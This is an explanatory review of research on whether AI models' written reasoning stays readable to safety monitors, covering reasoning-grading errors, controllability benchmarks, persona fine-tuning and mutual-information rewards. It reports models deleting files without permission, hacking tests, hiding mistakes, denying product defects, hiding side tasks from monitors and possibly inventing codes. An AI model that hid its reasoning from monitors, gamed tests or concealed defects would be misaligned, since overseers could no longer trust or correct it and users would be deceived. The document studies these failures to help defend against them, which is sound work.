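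The model's written reasoning can also affect its actions. Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before an early version of Mythos Preview took a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue each session many times. The model was generally less likely to take the action when it deliberated in its reasoning first, apparently because it then gave the risks more attention. If grading had discouraged the model from writing about those risks, the grading might have removed a safeguard as well as a warning to overseers. Anthropic did not test whether that happened.

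### Comparing models with and without the error

None of this evidence can isolate the effect of the grading, because Anthropic has not published results for a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error. Anthropic had also never applied these tools to training on this scale before, so nobody knows whether earlier models had similar unwritten thoughts as often. It later reported that activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of grading that neither the prompts nor the responses mentioned. This figure doesn't help identify the cause without matching figures for models whose reasoning nobody graded.

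An easier check would compare the model's reasoning in the affected areas with its reasoning elsewhere. A reader of Redwood's article wondered whether Mythos Preview might control its reasoning differently in programming than in office work, computer use or science. If it were less open only in the affected areas, that would suggest that the error was the cause. But people use these systems differently in each area, and some tasks need more written reasoning than others, so the comparison would have to include an otherwise similar model without the error.

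A decisive experiment would start two groups of training runs from the same version of the model, with the same tasks, graders and amount of training. The affected graders would see the reasoning in only one group. Each group would need several runs, because the results of reinforcement learning can vary by chance. Researchers would then give the models from both groups the same new tasks and compare their actions, reasoning and activations. The researchers' tools would need to work equally well on both groups, since training can change how a model represents a thought as well as whether it writes the thought down.

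If both groups took the same actions and had the same unwritten thoughts about graders, but the group with graded reasoning mentioned those thoughts less often, the grading would have changed what the model wrote without apparently changing its decisions. If that group also deleted tests more often or hid more mistakes, the grading would have changed its behaviour too. To test whether the missing text was responsible, the researchers could put the omitted thoughts back into the reasoning and see whether the behaviour returned to normal.

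They would also need enough samples to detect rare thoughts. If a bad goal appears in 0.1% of a model's traces, there is about a 37% chance that it won't appear in a sample of 1,000, and less than a 1% chance that it won't appear in a sample of 5,000. Finding no mentions in 5,000 traces from the runs with graded reasoning, and about five in 5,000 from the other runs, would therefore be much stronger evidence of suppression than a change in an overall score.

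OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to this experiment. It is evidence that the grading didn't broadly damage that model's monitorability. It could also help test Redwood's example if OpenAI searched both versions for rare mentions of bad goals and published the counts. GPT-5.4 Thinking and Mythos Preview would need their own reruns, which only the companies that trained them can do.

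## Training models to restyle their reasoning or make it more informative

Accidental grading may change a model's reasoning as a side effect. Developers can also train the reasoning deliberately without penalising any particular thought. They can teach a model to write its reasoning in a different form, or reward reasoning that is more informative about the output that follows.

### Following instructions about reasoning

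A model that could freely choose what to write in its reasoning could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. Researchers call this ability CoT controllability and measure it by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain keyword. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports results for 13 models on more than 13,000 such tasks.

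The models followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces, depending on the model. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) notes that models control their final outputs much better than their reasoning. Its partial explanation for the failures is that an instruction makes a compliant opening to the reasoning more likely, but the model's usual openings remain even more likely.

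Among open models, larger ones had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and thinking for longer reduced that control. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI saw the low scores as good news for monitoring but warned that nobody yet knew why they were low or whether they would stay low.

The fall in OLMo's score may be consistent with the November finding by Pachocki's team that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, although the two seem to conflict. The OLMo run trained only on mathematics, so nothing in it would have maintained the model's ability to follow style instructions. Commercial training covers many more tasks, some of which probably reward following instructions closely.

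Scores had already been rising between releases. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026) list 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's range also left out at least one strong performer, according to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (Cheng, 2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the benchmark existed, still had more control over its reasoning in October 2026 than any newer model.

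Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh also raised the score with little training. They had four open models solve problems, then edited the traces to fit an instruction, for instance by deleting the commas, putting everything in capitals or translating the text. Fine-tuning on 240 of these traces raised the models' average score on a different set of instructions from 2.9% to 8.8%. With so few examples, fine-tuning probably brought out an ability the models already had. One fine-tuned model put "meow" between its words but no longer reasoned coherently.

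### Mathematics in other voices

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ability to control its reasoning leads a model to reveal less. They took 15,000 mathematics problems that required written reasoning and that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had solved. GPT-5.5 rewrote each reasoning trace in the voice of a different persona and kept the final answer. The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten traces. None of the personas was malicious, and no example involved avoiding a monitor.

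The fine-tuned model became much better at following other instructions about its reasoning. To see what else had changed, the researchers gave it a main task and a side task in the same prompt, such as a math problem and a small coding problem. A monitor read the model's reasoning, but only the main task's part of the prompt, and had to detect whether the model was also working on something else. In the conditions described here, the researchers did not ask the model to keep the side task out of its reasoning.

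The monitorability score, g-mean², fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the fine-tuned one. The researchers had set the monitor to flag about 5% of innocent traces. At exactly 5%, these scores would mean the monitor caught about 99% of the original model's side tasks and 72% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's traces were also shorter, but they revealed less even when the researchers compared traces of similar length.

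It also revealed less on two of the four tests in which a hint or advice might influence the answer. Shorter traces explained part of the difference.

Side tasks that needed written reasoning were harder to leave out. The fine-tuned model's score was 0.16 below the original model's on physics side tasks it could solve without writing, and 0.07 below on those that required writing. When the side task was a competitive programming problem, the monitor still caught nearly everything. The researchers also trained Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, on persona rewrites and tested it as an agent. Its score was close to 1 on tasks that took many steps and lower on those that took few.

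In Korbak's terms, persona training mostly reduced the model's propensity to write out reasoning it didn't need. That leaves less protection as models become able to do more without written reasoning. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can do this way has roughly doubled each year.

The score counts only side tasks that the model completed, so the model can't have needed the missing text to complete them. The training therefore seems to have changed what the model disclosed more than what it did. Telling the model to state any hidden objective or outside influence also restored much of the missing information. On science questions with hints, this instruction raised the score to about the original model's level.

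Yong and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. One possibility is that GPT-5.5's rewrites covered only the mathematics and the persona, so the model learned to leave out remarks about anything else in the prompt.

### Correcting two tokens at a time

Training on a fully rewritten trace teaches the model to imitate every word, including many that needed no correction. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed as little of the trace as possible in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They gave Qwen3-32B a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, then let it start. An editor (a program or another language model) found the first place where the trace broke the instruction and replaced just enough text to fix it. Qwen then continued from the correction until it broke the instruction again.

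The corrections averaged fewer than two tokens, and only they served as training targets. If $s_k$ is the prompt and everything written up to the $k$-th failure, and $y_k^*$ is the correction, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y_k^* \mid s_k)\big]$$

A further term keeps the model's predictions between corrections close to those of the original.

A correction can change much of the text that follows it. In the paper's example, the model must reason in Chinese and answer in English, but it starts reasoning in English. After a few corrections, it continues in Chinese on its own, but then it also gives the answer in Chinese, which requires one more correction.

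The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on whole corrected traces with training on the corrections alone. The fixed corrections come from the original model's attempts, while the updated ones come from new attempts the model makes during training. For the last two rows, the researchers removed the instruction about the reasoning.

| Measure | Before training | Whole traces | Fixed corrections | Updated corrections |
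|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the kinds of instruction it trained on | 13% | 40% | 87% | 97% |
| Follows new kinds of instruction | 2% | 5% | 68% | 34% |
| Right answers on the same kinds of problem | 96% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Right answers on olympiad problems | 61% | 61% | 57% | 59% |

The whole-trace method and the fixed corrections used the same traces, so the large gap between them comes from where in the traces each applied the training signal. When every token counts equally, a few corrected tokens contribute very little to training.

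The answers hardly changed on average, as Yakovleva and colleagues wanted. Those figures show that the model kept its ability when it reasoned in its usual way, but not whether it reaches answers differently when it follows an instruction. The average could also stay similar even if results on individual problems changed. An editor could use the same method to replace the first false step in a proof, but that edit would be meant to change the answer.

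### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

None of this training asks whether the reasoning tells a reader what the model will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward that directly, using mutual information. This is a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. Here it measures how much easier the output is to predict for someone who has read the reasoning as well as the prompt. With $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the output, it is

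$$I(Y; C \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the output is just as predictable from the prompt alone, the mutual information is zero.

To estimate it, the researchers sample $n$ attempts at the same prompt and check how likely the model finds each output after its own reasoning, compared with the average over all $n$ pieces of reasoning. The reward for attempt $i$ is

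$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. All the probabilities come from the model itself, so the method needs no human labels and no monitor that the model could learn to evade.

In a version of the supplier example with new invented numbers and one-token answers, the model argues for Alder and answers "Alder" in seven of eight attempts. In the other, it argues for Birch and answers "Birch". After each piece of reasoning, the model gives the answer it argued for a probability of 0.9 and the other answer 0.1. The average probability of "Alder" across the eight attempts is 0.8, so each Alder attempt earns $\ln(0.9/0.8) \approx 0.12$. The average probability of "Birch" is 0.2, so the Birch attempt earns $\ln(0.9/0.2) \approx 1.50$. If the model had given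 "Alder" a probability of 0.9 whatever it wrote, the Alder attempts would have earned nothing.

The Birch attempt gets the highest reward because its answer is unusual, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In practice, the researchers cap rewards within each group at the 75th percentile to concentrate training on the least informative reasoning. In this example, the cap would also remove Birch's advantage.

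A model could also score well by inventing a code, in which some innocent phrase always came before a particular action. To discourage this, the researchers limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. They measure the change with the χ² divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y \frac{(p(y) - q(y))^2}{q(y)}$$

where $q$ is the original model's distribution over outputs after that reasoning and $p$ is the trained model's. Giving an old phrase a new meaning would use up the allowance quickly. The limit doesn't restrict which reasoning the model writes, so its overall behaviour can still change a good deal.

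### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tried the reward on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative.

The first model, GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained to write shorter reasoning. A judging model rated how complete and understandable its traces were, from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new reward recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

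The coding model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that had learned to hack tests under a penalty on suspicious reasoning, as in the group's earlier study. The last was a customer-support model that concealed product defects. It had trained on invented documents, some of which described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. Although the documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, the model began to write less openly. (*The First Few Tokens Matter* cites a finding that models with more control over their reasoning are more prone to this.)

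The table shows how often the coding model hacked and the support model denied a defect.

| Model | Hacks or denials | Correct code or honest disclosure | Share of hacks or denials the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| Coding, after, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% |
| Support, before | 55.6% | 17.3% | 39.5% |
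| Support, after | 24.5% | 74.6% | 93.1% |
| Support, after, without the limit | 0% | 100% | none left to catch |

Removing the limit on changed outputs did no visible harm to the support model. But without the limit, the coding model wrote correct programs less than half as often, and the monitor raised false alarms on 20% of the coding model's honest attempts, up from 4%.

The paper's abstract states that the method recovers "most or all of the lost monitorability" in the three models. That is generous, because the monitor still missed most of the coding model's hacks, and for the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered less than half of the lost monitorability on two of the three question sets.

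### Undamaged models

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, separately on three sets of harmful requests. Two other models read part of its reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe, and both became more accurate on every set after the training. On HarmBench, one of the three sets, the better monitor's accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of a probe on the activations at the end of the partial reasoning also rose, from 71% to 80%.

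The researchers looked for consequential passages in traces from two other undamaged models. They had each model continue many times from successively longer parts of a trace, and counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points.

| Model and questions | Traces with a consequential passage, before | After |
|---|---|---|
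| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 15% | 18% |
| The same, with a cue favouring one answer | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 42% | 46% |

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a post also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise this as the reasoning becoming more relevant to the final answer. The evidence is fairly weak. The margins of error overlap in every row. On the ethical questions, the reasoning became about twice as long, which gives each trace more chances to contain a consequential passage, and the share of passages that were consequential fell. The model with shortened reasoning gives better support, because both measures rose and longer traces did not explain the increase in the share of consequential passages.

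A model can also earn the reward easily by stating its answer at the end of the reasoning. A line such as "so I'll recommend Alder" makes the output very predictable, even if the model chose Alder for reasons it never wrote down. A monitor could use the line to anticipate the model's action but would learn little about its cause. Garcia's results with corrupted answer lines suggest that such a line could even become consequential by this test, because some models copy it.

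### Revealing a process or replacing it

A model can earn the reward in two ways. In what Anwar and colleagues call revelation, it behaves as before but writes reasoning that exposes what it is doing. In replacement, it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The coding and support models both behaved better after training, so revelation can't fully explain either result.

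Multiplying the published rates gives rough estimates of how often each behaviour occurred. Among all the coding model's attempts, hacks that the monitor missed fell from 85% to 17%, while hacks that it caught rose from about 1% to 10%. The model therefore hacked less overall, but more of its hacks were visible to the monitor. For the support model, denials that the monitor missed fell from 34% to 2%, while those it caught stayed at 22–23%. The simplest explanation is that training replaced the hidden denials with honest answers and left the visible ones unchanged. But it could also have made some hidden denials visible while turning an equal number of visible ones into honest answers.

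For the coding model, the researchers separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the code-writing by having the old and new models each write code from the other's reasoning. The improvement came mainly from the new model's reasoning. Given the same reasoning, the old model wrote correct code about as often as the new one. This is strong evidence that the change in behavior came through the reasoning text, although the training method encourages that result by applying the reward only to the reasoning tokens and limiting changes in what follows them.

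The reward doesn't favour honesty, so something else must explain the better conduct. Reasoning that reads the same before a hack and before an honest program doesn't help to predict which will follow, so it gets little reward. Honest reasoning followed by honest code gets more, and so would an open plan to hack followed by a hack. Which of these the model learns depends on what it can already do and how easily training can reach each behaviour. The support model had disclosed defects 99% of the time before it learned to conceal them, so honest behaviour was easy for training to reach. A model without an honest alternative might learn to announce its misconduct and continue it.

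Pressure from a monitor can make a model's reasoning less informative. Cheng quotes a Google safety document reporting that, in a small training run where the grader could see the reasoning, the share of reward hacks the model did not mention rose from 11% to 36%. Under the mutual-information reward, a model gains nothing by not mentioning a hack unless the rest of its reasoning still predicts the hack. This reward also did not meaningfully increase controllability on science questions after the researchers adjusted for reasoning length.

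The result on SORRY-Bench, another of the three sets of harmful requests, comes closest to a case where training revealed the model's decisions without changing them. The rate of unsafe responses stayed at about 22%, yet both monitors predicted them better. The activation probe also improved, from 69% to 74%, so the training changed more than the wording a monitor reads. Since the probe reads activations computed from the new text, its improvement doesn't show whether the model now decides earlier or only writes its decision down sooner. Running the original model on the new reasoning and applying a probe there would help distinguish the two.
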